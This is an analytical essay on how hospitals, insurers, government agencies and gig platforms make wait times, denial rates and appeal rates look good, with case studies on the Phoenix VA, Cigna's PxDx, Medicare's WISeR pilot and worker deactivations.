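Sharon Helman, the director, had made faster access her "Wildly Important Goal". She measured it by the time until a doctor's third-next free appointment, a common industry metric that excludes the first two openings because they may be cancellations. For new patients, the average fell from 231 days in October 2012 to about 12 days in August 2013. Part of the drop came from moving distant appointments to earlier dates, but schedulers also held back requests and left slots empty. By August, about 1,200 veterans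 were on the electronic waiting list.

In February 2014 the hospital's chief of primary care, Christopher Burke, explained to a colleague that the share of new patients seen within 14 days had dropped from 50 to 35 percent because the clerks had become better at taking people off the waiting list. Filling all the free slots over the next 90 days would shrink the list further and make the figure look even worse. When a doctor at another VA facility asked how Phoenix had cut its waits from 238 days to seven, Burke wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?"

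The motives were mixed. Helman received a pay rise and an $8,495 award, which the department later withdrew, and doctors' pay depended partly on the wait for the third-next free appointment. Some schedulers said they had changed dates under pressure to meet the targets, but others had learned to enter dates this way. Only about half of the primary care schedulers had completed their training. A data fault also made national statistics show fewer than 300 people on Phoenix's official list instead of 1,400.

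Similar practices existed across the VA, and the department had warned against many of them in a 2010 memorandum. After the interim report, the VA removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. The Inspector General examined the records of 3,409 patients and found that 28 had clinically significant delays linked to access or scheduling. Six of them had died, but the evidence did not establish that delays caused their deaths.

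### Cigna's PxDx system

An organisation can also cut its response time by replacing a slow review with a fast refusal. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the American insurer Cigna uses to review claims for care that patients have already received. Cigna has a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay for particular tests and treatments. An algorithm flags claims that do not match the list, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds.

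Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One of them denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

The system also changed which claims Cigna refused. According to former executives, an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims without review until PxDx cut the cost of refusing them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had paid every claim for the test until then. Cigna added the test after a company presentation estimated that doing so would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

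A response time that stops at the first decision leaves out the months a patient may spend on appeals. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had shown a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer found the test justified seven months after he had taken it. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the first decision would be final for most of these claims.

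Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also stressed that the reviews happen after treatment and so never deny care, though they can leave patients with the bill. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it picks out claims Cigna has a right to deny.

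The 1.2-second figure is good evidence that doctors did not read the files, but weak evidence of how many refusals were wrong. A simple rule can be right most of the time, and one successful appeal does not give an error rate. It was also unclear how many claims PxDx approved. Cigna's main motive seems to have been to save money, and it could have built such a system without caring about response times. But it did track speed in other work. A follow-up article, reposted by the American doctors' organisation PNHP, describes internal dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Some company doctors objected that they could not do the work well in that time.

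Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed and dismissed the claims for denied benefits, though the plaintiffs could amend them. He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

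By late August 2026 the case had two plaintiffs, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides asked for a little more time in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that the plaintiffs ask on 29 October 2026 to represent other patients in a class action, with written arguments on that request ending in March 2027. The previous schedule had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action is under way in Connecticut, but no trial has yet tested whether PxDx is lawful.

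### Chatbot containment

Companies that use chatbots for customer service often measure containment, the share of contacts that never reach a person. High containment saves money, but it can mean either that the chatbot answers most questions or that customers can't get past it.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a bank's chatbot, which solves 600 problems and passes the other 400 customers to staff. Containment, the share of contacts that never reach staff, is 60 percent. The bank then hides the option to speak to a person, and 250 of the 400 give up. Containment rises to 85 percent, although the chatbot still solves only 600 problems. If 100 of those who gave up try again the next day and give up again, containment rises to 86 percent, because each repeat attempt counts as another contained contact. Response times also improve, because the chatbot replies within seconds and fewer people queue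 for staff.

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction, and notes that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used them. The CFPB found chatbots useful for basic questions but less effective for complicated ones. Some customers got stuck in "doom loops" of unhelpful replies with no way to reach a person. One customer received a demand for a debt they did not recognise, and the company's chatbot kept telling them to log in to an account they did not have.

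Chatbots can also fail to register objections. According to the CFPB, some recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words, which is especially hard for people with limited English. A customer who types "I never bought this" may get a link to a help page without the bank counting a dispute. Containment can therefore lower an appeal rate as well as a response time.

The CFPB's evidence is mostly complaints, which show that these failures happen but not how often, because satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator. The report also cites a survey in which 78 percent of people who had used a chatbot needed a person afterwards, but the report does not measure containment at individual banks. It suggests that some companies may prefer automation because software is less likely to waive a fee.

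*Social Security Wait Time Jumps To An Hour* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the published average wait on the national telephone line of the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, fell from 27.9 minutes in 2024 to 15.9 minutes in 2025. Callers who immediately ask for a callback are counted as waiting zero minutes. Callers who stayed on the line until an employee answered waited 59 minutes on average, according to an audit by the agency's Inspector General reported by Nextgov/FCW. If everyone else counted as zero, an average of 15.9 minutes would mean that only about 27 percent of the counted callers stayed on hold.

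The wait-time figures left out calls that ended without service because callers hung up, missed a callback or got a busy signal. According to Fox News, the audit found about 25 million such calls in the 2025 fiscal year. Automated systems handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month, but as with containment, that count does not show how many callers got what they needed.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's audit, *SSA's Telephone Metrics*, examined whether the agency's figures were accurate and how much its service had changed. The Social Security Administration (2025) replied that the audit had confirmed its figures, which showed the average wait falling from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September while the agency served 65 percent more callers than the year before. The published average can be accurate by the agency's definition and still mislead someone who expects to speak to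 an employee within 16 minutes. A callback is convenient because callers can do something else while they wait, but they get no help with their problem until the agency calls.

In summer 2025 the Social Security Administration removed callback waits from its public reporting. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) quotes the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, as saying that it changed its metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling. That concern is reasonable, but the change leaves callers less able to judge whether to ask for a callback. In June 2026 Bisignano told Congress that the average wait had fallen below five minutes in May. The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* reports that Democratic lawmakers, policy experts and consumer groups doubt that such figures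 reflect the quality of the service.

### When speed is a real gain

Faster decisions often help people. Sutter describes an automated process for radiology requests, developed with a national insurer, that returns an answer within an hour with no staff work on either side. She reports a 92 percent success rate, though she does not define success and her company has an interest in the project.

Fast approvals are less risky than fast refusals. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer usually bears the cost and can check a sample of approvals later, whereas a patient who is wrongly refused one has to notice the mistake and appeal. A fast refusal can still be useful if it is correct and gives a clear reason, because the patient can look for another treatment sooner.

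Even in Phoenix, some of the improvement may have been real. In late 2012 the hospital tried to find earlier appointments for 2,501 new patients, some of whom had been booked almost a year ahead. By March 2014, 544 of them had still not had a primary care appointment. The third-next free appointment measures gaps in doctors' calendars, so it could not show this. The Inspector General had to follow the patients on the original list, including those who never got an appointment, to find out.

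## Denying people who are unlikely to object

An organisation can lower its appeal rate by denying people who are less likely to appeal, without making appeals any harder. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 requests a year. Half are from patients with a 30 percent chance of appealing, perhaps because their doctor's office employs someone to handle insurance disputes, and half are from patients with a 2 percent chance. The next year the insurer again wrongly denies 1,000 requests, but 900 are from the patients who rarely appeal. The expected number of appeals against these denials falls from 160 to 48.

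| | Wrong denials, likely appellants | Wrong denials, unlikely appellants | Appeals (all successful) | Appeal rate | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 500 | 500 | 160 | 16% | 840 |
| Second year | 100 | 900 | 48 | 4.8% | 952 |

The letters, forms and deadlines are the same in both years, and each patient is as likely to appeal as before, so an investigator looking for friction would find none. Only a breakdown by group would reveal the shift, because the appeal rates within the groups stay at 30 and 2 percent.

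An insurer can come to deny people who are unlikely to object without anyone planning it. A manager might check every quarter which denials the insurer had to reverse, and tell reviewers to deny those treatments less often. This is partly learning from mistakes, but if the doctors who provide one treatment always appeal and the doctors who provide another never do, the manager only hears about mistakes with the first treatment, and the remaining denials gradually concentrate on the second.

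### What a wrong denial is worth

Suppose a wrong denial saves an insurer $1,000 unless the patient appeals. A patient who appeals always wins, and the insurer then pays for the care and spends another $200 on handling the appeal. If p is the chance of an appeal, the insurer's expected gain from the denial is

1,000 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 1,000 − 1,200p.

This is positive whenever p is below 1,000/1,200, or about 83 percent. Denying a patient with an 80 percent chance of appealing is worth only $40, compared with $760 at a 20 percent chance and $976 at 2 percent. Denial is profitable in nearly every realistic case, and most profitable when the patient is least likely to appeal.

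Making lost appeals more expensive for insurers does less to prevent wrong denials when few patients appeal. If 11.5 percent of patients appeal, each lost appeal would have to cost the insurer about $7,700 before a wrong denial stopped being profitable. At 2 percent, it would have to cost $49,000. The insurer pays the penalty only when someone appeals, so it gives the least protection to patients who don't.

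The calculation leaves out several costs. An untreated patient may need more expensive care later, members may switch to another insurer, and a regulator or court may punish a pattern of bad denials. It also assumes that the insurer knows a denial is wrong, which is probably rare. The incentive is more likely to affect how carefully the insurer checks doubtful files. Proper checks cost money, and an insurer that expects few appeals, as Cigna did with PxDx, has little financial reason to pay for them.

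### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays claims directly, or choose Medicare Advantage, where the government pays a private insurer to cover them. The insurer keeps what it does not spend on care, within limits.

Medicare Advantage insurers must report their prior authorization decisions to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The health policy organisation KFF analyses these reports, most recently in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The last two counts in the table are calculated from KFF's percentages.

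| | Number in 2024 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

Appeals therefore reversed about 9 in every 100 denials, and some 3.6 million denials went uncontested. If one in five of those was wrong, about 730,000 errors remained, nearly twice as many as appeals corrected. But the true share could just as easily be one in fifty. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the 80.7 percent reversal rate does not apply to those who didn't. KFF also points out that a denial may be overturned only because the first request lacked documents, so the reviewer may have judged the original file correctly.

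Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent, while the overturn rate stayed above 80 percent every year. If the additional appellants had mostly had weak cases, the overturn rate should have fallen noticeably. This suggests that many people with winning cases did not appeal in 2019, but the evidence is weak because insurers may also have changed what they denied.

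Appeal rates vary widely by insurer. Patients or their doctors appealed 19.9 percent of CVS Health's denials but 1.6 percent of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan's. On the assumptions above, a wrong denial is worth $761 at the first rate and $981 at the second. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before anyone files a request. Its higher figure therefore doesn't make it the worse offender. Kaiser also had the lowest overturn rate, 51.0 percent, which is consistent with either better first decisions or a stricter appeals process. Centene overturned 95.5 percent of appealed denials and had the second-highest denial rate, at 12.3 percent of requests.

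The denial rate is a poor guide to how many refusals patients face, because the number of requests per member varies between insurers. UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8 percent of requests, Humana 5.8 percent and Elevance Health 4.2 percent. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member, Humana 2.2 and Elevance 3.0, so each issued about 13 denials for every 100 members.

### Who appeals

If appeals mainly reflected mistakes, people would appeal most where the insurer was most often wrong. Traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services, provides a small test of this. KFF gives appeal figures for three categories for fiscal year 2022. The last column is the product of the two percentages in each row.

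| | Denials appealed | Appeals successful | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated non-emergency ambulance trips | 19.6% | 26.3% | 52 |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 15 |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 10 |

People appealed equipment denials least and won those appeals most often. An agency that judged its reviewers by their appeal rate would have rated equipment as their best category. The success rate may be high because people appealed only the most obvious mistakes. The amount at stake probably also affects how often denials are appealed. An ambulance company that drives the same patient to treatment several times a week may lose dozens of fares through one denial, while a supplier of a single brace loses one sale. The whole programme had fewer than 5,000 appeals that year, so the equipment figure in particular rests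 on small numbers.

In these cases the appeal often comes from a company that wants to be paid, and the company's resources may predict an appeal better than the patient's need does. The public data cannot show whether older, sicker or poorer patients appeal less, because Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for whole contracts, most of which include several plans. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect figures by plan and by service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Those figures would show which treatments have denials that are rarely appealed, but not necessarily which patients rarely appeal.

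An insurer can estimate which patients are unlikely to appeal a denial because it knows every patient's age, diagnosis and address, which doctor sent the request, and whether that doctor's office has appealed before.

### Predicting appeals at UnitedHealthcare

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS handled requests for post-acute care, which people receive after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home or rehabilitation clinic. Using internal company documents, the staff found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review process.

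The same investigation found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which post-acute care denials people would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. This is the closest thing to documentary evidence that an insurer has considered the calculation described above, but it does not show that the company built such a model or used one to decide whom to refuse. UnitedHealth objected that the Senate staff had misrepresented Medicare Advantage and the company's clinical practices.

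This kind of prediction also has a good use. Suppose two patients would each have a 90 percent chance of winning an appeal, but one has a 50 percent chance of appealing and the other has a 1 percent chance. A company that wants to avoid mistakes would approve both requests because both appeals would probably succeed. One that wants to avoid reversals would multiply each patient's two chances, get 45 percent and 0.9 percent, and approve only the first request. Both companies could truthfully call their model a tool for reducing overturned denials. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know whether the chance of an appeal influenced the decision.

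nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In November 2023 the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care too early. They also allege that it did so knowing that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders would appeal and that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed.

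UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps care providers and families plan what support a patient will need, and that coverage decisions follow CMS criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He also excused the plaintiffs from first exhausting Medicare's appeals process. He did not decide whether the allegations are true.

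News coverage often repeated the complaint's claim that the tool had a 90 percent error rate. The reversals don't establish that rate, because 998 of every 1,000 denials were never appealed. The 0.2 percent appeal rate is far below the 11.5 percent that KFF found for Medicare Advantage denials of all kinds, so it may not describe these patients well. Under the assumptions above, though, a wrong denial would be profitable at either rate.

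### How WISeR pays its vendors

In Medicare Advantage, the incentive to deny is a side effect of how the government pays insurers. In 2026 CMS introduced a more direct incentive in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The model began on 1 January in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. Six private companies, one per state, use AI and clinical staff to review requests for more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

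A doctor is not required to ask in advance, but if the doctor treats the patient without asking, Medicare withholds payment until the vendor has reviewed the claim.

According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), CMS pays the vendors nothing for an approval. For a denial that stands, it starts from a regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare has recently spent when patients in the state received the treatment. It subtracts a discount for the share of such claims that Medicare already refused before WISeR, then pays the vendor 25 percent of the rest, adjusted for quality.

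If a treatment has a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 10 percent, $900 is left, of which the vendor's share is $225. The quality adjustment depends on the points the vendor earns for things like accuracy and timeliness.

| Quality score | Share of payment kept | Payment per denial in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $225.00 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $213.75 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $202.50 |

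The worst possible score therefore costs the vendor $22.50 per denial. A careful vendor would earn $225,000 from 1,000 paid denials, and a vendor with the lowest score would earn more than that from 1,112.

The vendor loses its whole payment for a denial if someone gets it reversed. This can happen when the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the vendor approves it, or when Medicare pays after a successful appeal. If the appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the vendor, CMS takes the money back. The calculation is similar to the earlier one for the insurer. If each reversal also costs the vendor $45 in handling, a denial worth $225 is profitable on average as long as the chance of reversal is below 83 percent.

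Formal appeals are harder to reach than this suggests. A doctor whose request is denied under WISeR can resubmit it as often as necessary and can ask to discuss a resubmission with one of the vendor's clinicians, but neither counts as an appeal. Medicare's appeal rights apply only after the doctor has provided the treatment anyway, billed for it and had the claim refused. A clinic that cannot risk going unpaid for an expensive implant will not do that, so its patient has no denied claim to appeal and the vendor keeps its payment. An appeal rate for WISeR would omit these patients.

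The guide also allows a vendor to refuse a request that contains technical errors or lacks documents. If the doctor's office never resubmits the request, the vendor can be paid for that denial like any other. A request sent more than 120 days after the original decision counts as a new one, so approving it does not cancel the payment for the first denial.

### WISeR's first months

CMS was soon dissatisfied with several of its vendors. The evidence comes from records that EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

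- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in early February, some of them 23 days old. It was supposed to decide within three days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all, according to a CMS letter of 27 February.
- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters. CMS also mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's rules.
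- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments.

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter, which joined about a month after the others, blamed a shortened start-up period. It said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. Even if that is true, missing and blank letters make it harder for doctors to resubmit.

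By September, CMS had also required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). In one extreme case in the records, a request went unanswered for 83 days.

EFF also reports that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. By comparison, Medicare's older prior authorization programmes denied 22.9 percent of requests in 2024. But a high denial rate doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, because CMS picked these treatments on suspicion of overuse and doctors were filling in unfamiliar paperwork. The records also show that, about a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until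 the software was ready, a choice that a company interested only in payments for denials would be unlikely to make.

Hanson cites an April survey of 16 hospitals, conducted by the Washington State Hospital Association and published by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. The hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* retells the story of an Oklahoma cattle rancher who had received a back injection every three months for years and now drove ten hours in total to get one approved.

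### The fall in treatments

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used a database of more than 310 million patient records to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the listed treatments in each state and month. They then compared the change from 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026 in the six WISeR states with the change in the rest of the country. This comparison removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as a treatment becoming less common.

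HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0 percent relative to the other states, and the remaining treatments on the list by 19.5 percent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a drop of about 20 percent for the listed services, but that figure fits only the treatments other than steroid injections. Judging from the published changes, both groups together fell by about 16 percent.

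The requirement itself probably caused most of the drop in treatment in the six states. Neprash and Barnett also looked at procedures that CMS had planned to include but left out, and found no real drop. Anything else that reduced treatment in those states would probably have affected these procedures too.

Neprash said the study could not determine whether the care that disappeared "was wasteful or necessary". So CMS can describe the drop as avoided waste, and its critics can describe it as refused care. The records show that fewer people had an injection, but not how many of those who went without needed one or how they fared.

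The drop doesn't measure denials either. Some doctors may have stopped asking because the paperwork took too long or because they knew the request would fail review. A request that nobody makes produces no denial and no appeal, so it changes neither rate, and it earns the vendor nothing because CMS pays only for denials. Some patients may still have been waiting for treatment. Money Talks News reports that the gap for back injections shrank from roughly 21 percent between January and March to 9 percent between April and June. The early backlog may have postponed some injections, which would explain the narrowing, but doctors may also have become better at the paperwork. For the other treatments, the gap narrowed only from 21 to 18 percent, so delays at the launch are a less convincing explanation.

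### CMS's safeguards

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that its payment rules discourage bad denials rather than encourage them. A licensed clinician has to review every denial and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria, which WISeR does not change. Vendors get one payment per patient and treatment, however often a doctor resubmits, and they bear the cost of every further review, so a sloppy first denial can cost them money. CMS audits their decisions and can withhold payment or remove a vendor from the programme for poor performance.

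This argument has some merit. In WISeR the person who objects is usually a doctor or supplier with money at stake, and resubmitting costs less than a formal appeal. If nearly every doctor with a good case resubmitted, the chance of reversal could rise above the break-even point, and wrong denials would lose money. Removal is also a much more serious threat than a 10 percent pay cut, and the letters show that CMS was willing to pressure vendors within weeks.

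However, the rules on resubmission and repayment work only when somebody persists in challenging a denial. They therefore do much more to deter wrong denials against well-staffed clinics than against small practices. The clinician's review covers everyone, but its value depends on how long the clinician spends on each file and how willing they are to overrule the software. TechTarget reports that critics worry busy clinicians tend to defer to the AI's recommendation.

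The audits are the most promising of these safeguards, because CMS can examine a denial whether or not anyone has contested it. Their effectiveness depends on how many uncontested denials they cover and what happens to a vendor that does badly. A bad audit can lower the vendor's quality score by at most the 10 percent cut, so any strong deterrent has to come from CMS's power to withhold payments or end the contract. According to Healthcare Dive, members of Congress have asked CMS when it will release the audits and how many denials vendors reverse after talking to the doctor.

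CMS is also introducing an exemption for doctors and suppliers who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90 percent of them approved. This spares reliable practices the paperwork. But vendors lose the chance to be paid for denying those practices' requests, and the vendors decide whether a practice reaches 90 percent.

Vinay Rathi, who led a JAMA commentary on WISeR, says in Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* that the model could save meaningful sums and deter unnecessary care. But he finds it unusual that CMS did not ask for public comment before settling the design. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS was legally required to submit the document launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect.

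Congress has so far left WISeR running. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred all federal funding for the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Opponents will have another chance to block the pilot when the temporary government funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

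A CMS planning document from June 2025 that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possible additions to the pilot. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre responsible for WISeR, said in June 2026 that the agency was not considering any changes to the pilot's list of services.

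## How algorithmic management closes off workers' objections

Under WISeR, the person who contests a denial is often a doctor or supplier with office staff. A courier whose delivery app stops offering work usually objects alone, by email or through the app, and earns nothing from it while waiting for an answer.

Such decisions are part of algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as the use of software, sometimes including AI, to automate all or part of what human managers have traditionally done. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. More than 6,000 mid-level managers took part, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.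 The survey found that 90 percent of US firms and 79 percent of European firms used such tools, according to *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* on the workplace blog New Stardom.

These figures include a lot of fairly harmless software. The OECD lists 15 uses, from drawing up work schedules to sanctioning poor performance, and its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports that tools for evaluating workers are highly prevalent only in the United States. The managers thought the software improved their decisions, despite concerns such as unclear accountability, but they would struggle to report workers' objections that never reached them.

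On ride-hailing and delivery platforms, the same app assigns work, measures it and handles messages between worker and company. When a platform deactivates workers, removing their access to work, it may also cut them off from the records they need to object.

### From the signal to the reply

A deactivation starts with a signal about the worker, such as a customer complaint or a late delivery. The signal can be misleading even if nobody lies. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a study of seven US platforms, describes Juan D. (a pseudonym), a Houston driver for Amazon's parcel delivery app, Flex. His warehouse ran late, so he set off an hour behind schedule, and he could not reach one of the addresses. Amazon lowered his standing from "Fair" to "At-Risk", the level at which drivers may lose access to the app. He emailed an explanation, but says the company did not care.

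Six of the platforms also check workers' selfies against the photo on file. In 2019 a US government laboratory found that commercial software of this kind wrongly rejected women and people with darker skin more often than others. A British union has documented at least 35 Uber drivers who apparently lost their accounts because of such errors.

Software then compares the signals with a threshold or a pattern and flags the worker. In November 2020 the grocery delivery company Shipt told Sandra C., a worker in Austin, that more than 10 percent of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month, or less than 2 percent. She decided the course would be easier than an appeal. Five days after she completed it, Shipt deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more before she got her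 account back. She never appealed the original mistake, so it could not have raised Shipt's appeal rate.

The New York Taxi Workers Alliance and a legal defence fund surveyed 341 drivers whom Uber or Lyft had deactivated. According to Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers*, more than two-thirds said they had received no notice before they lost access, and many said they never learned the details of the accusation. A driver who is told only "fraud" does not know which trip to explain. The records that might help, such as trip histories and earnings statements, are often in the app the driver can no longer access.

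Workers then have to find the appeals process. This generally means using the app or emailing call-centre staff who, according to Human Rights Watch, have little authority to overturn the original decision. These staff can close a case with a polite standard reply, without any review. Deadlines make appealing harder when the reasons for the decision are vague. If workers have ten days to appeal and spend a week finding out what the complaint was, they have three days left to collect evidence.

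Even a successful appeal can take months. Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber in Seattle for nearly ten years when, he said, a drunk passenger attacked him. The police found that he was not at fault, but Uber had already deactivated him, and he could not get a response. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that Uber replied the following March, after a drivers' support centre took up his case, and reactivated him in August, almost 11 months after deactivating him. Abdella could still drive for Lyft, but he got much less work there. A driver without a second app may have to take another job and then have little reason to continue the appeal.

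Some workers do not object because they fear drawing attention to themselves. Drivers in Seattle focus groups told researchers that they had lost access over complaints that passengers had made up or filed in retaliation. The researchers concluded that fear of deactivation leads drivers to underreport unsafe conditions. A driver who does not report an aggressive passenger may have no record to cite if that passenger later complains.

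### Penalties without a deactivation

A platform can also penalise workers by offering them less work. Shipt gives its highest-paying orders to the shoppers with the highest customer ratings. In September 2023 Elizabeth S., a shopper in Michigan, got two ratings of four stars out of five. She told Human Rights Watch that she earned less than $150 the next Sunday instead of her usual $200. She appealed against one of the ratings and lost. Isabel H., a shopper in Houston, got one star from a customer whose groceries were out of stock, and needed two weeks to recover.

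An appeal rate that covers only deactivations leaves out workers who are offered less work instead. Suppose a platform deactivates 100 workers a year and 20 of them appeal. If it instead deactivates 50 and cuts the offers it sends to the other 50, it might receive ten appeals against deactivations. The rate would stay at 20 percent, but the platform could report half as many deactivations and half as many appeals. The workers with fewer offers may not know there is a decision to contest, because a cut in offers looks the same in the app as a quiet week.

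### What the surveys can show

Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. It worked with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, which hired one platform worker in each of three cities to recruit others. The recruiters used social media and handed out flyers with a QR code at places such as restaurants, supermarkets and airports. Respondents received a $15 gift card. Of the 1,028 people who opened the questionnaire, 476 answered at least one question. Human Rights Watch kept 127 responses after removing outliers and those that were ineligible, unreliable or duplicates.

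Forty of the 127 workers, or 31 percent, said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and 65 said they were fearful or very fearful of deactivation. A third of the 40 said they had received no explanation, and more than a third said they could not work out how to appeal. Nearly half said the platform had eventually cleared them of wrongdoing.

Human Rights Watch sees this as a sign of a high error rate. But nearly half of 40 is fewer than 20 people, and nobody checked their accounts against the companies' records. Even if every account is accurate, the error rate could be higher than the share of people cleared, because some of the others may have been innocent but unable to prove it.

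The recruitment could have distorted the results in either direction. Workers with a grievance have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about working conditions, particularly one that a drivers' association promotes. But recruiters who look for drivers at an airport will miss those who have permanently lost their accounts. Suppose 300 of a city's 1,000 drivers have been deactivated at some point, half of them permanently. Recruiters at the airport can meet only the 850 who still have accounts. About 18 percent of those 850 have been deactivated, and all of the deactivated drivers in that group were reinstated. Among all 1,000 drivers, 30 percent have been deactivated and only half of those were reinstated. Online recruitment reaches some of the missing drivers, but it is hard to know how many.

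Human Rights Watch says that its survey results do not generalise to other workers. It also interviewed 95 workers, and their accounts largely agree with the survey, but it found many of them through the same association and another workers' group. Human Rights Watch writes in *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) that platforms in many countries can suspend workers, often without transparency or effective recourse.

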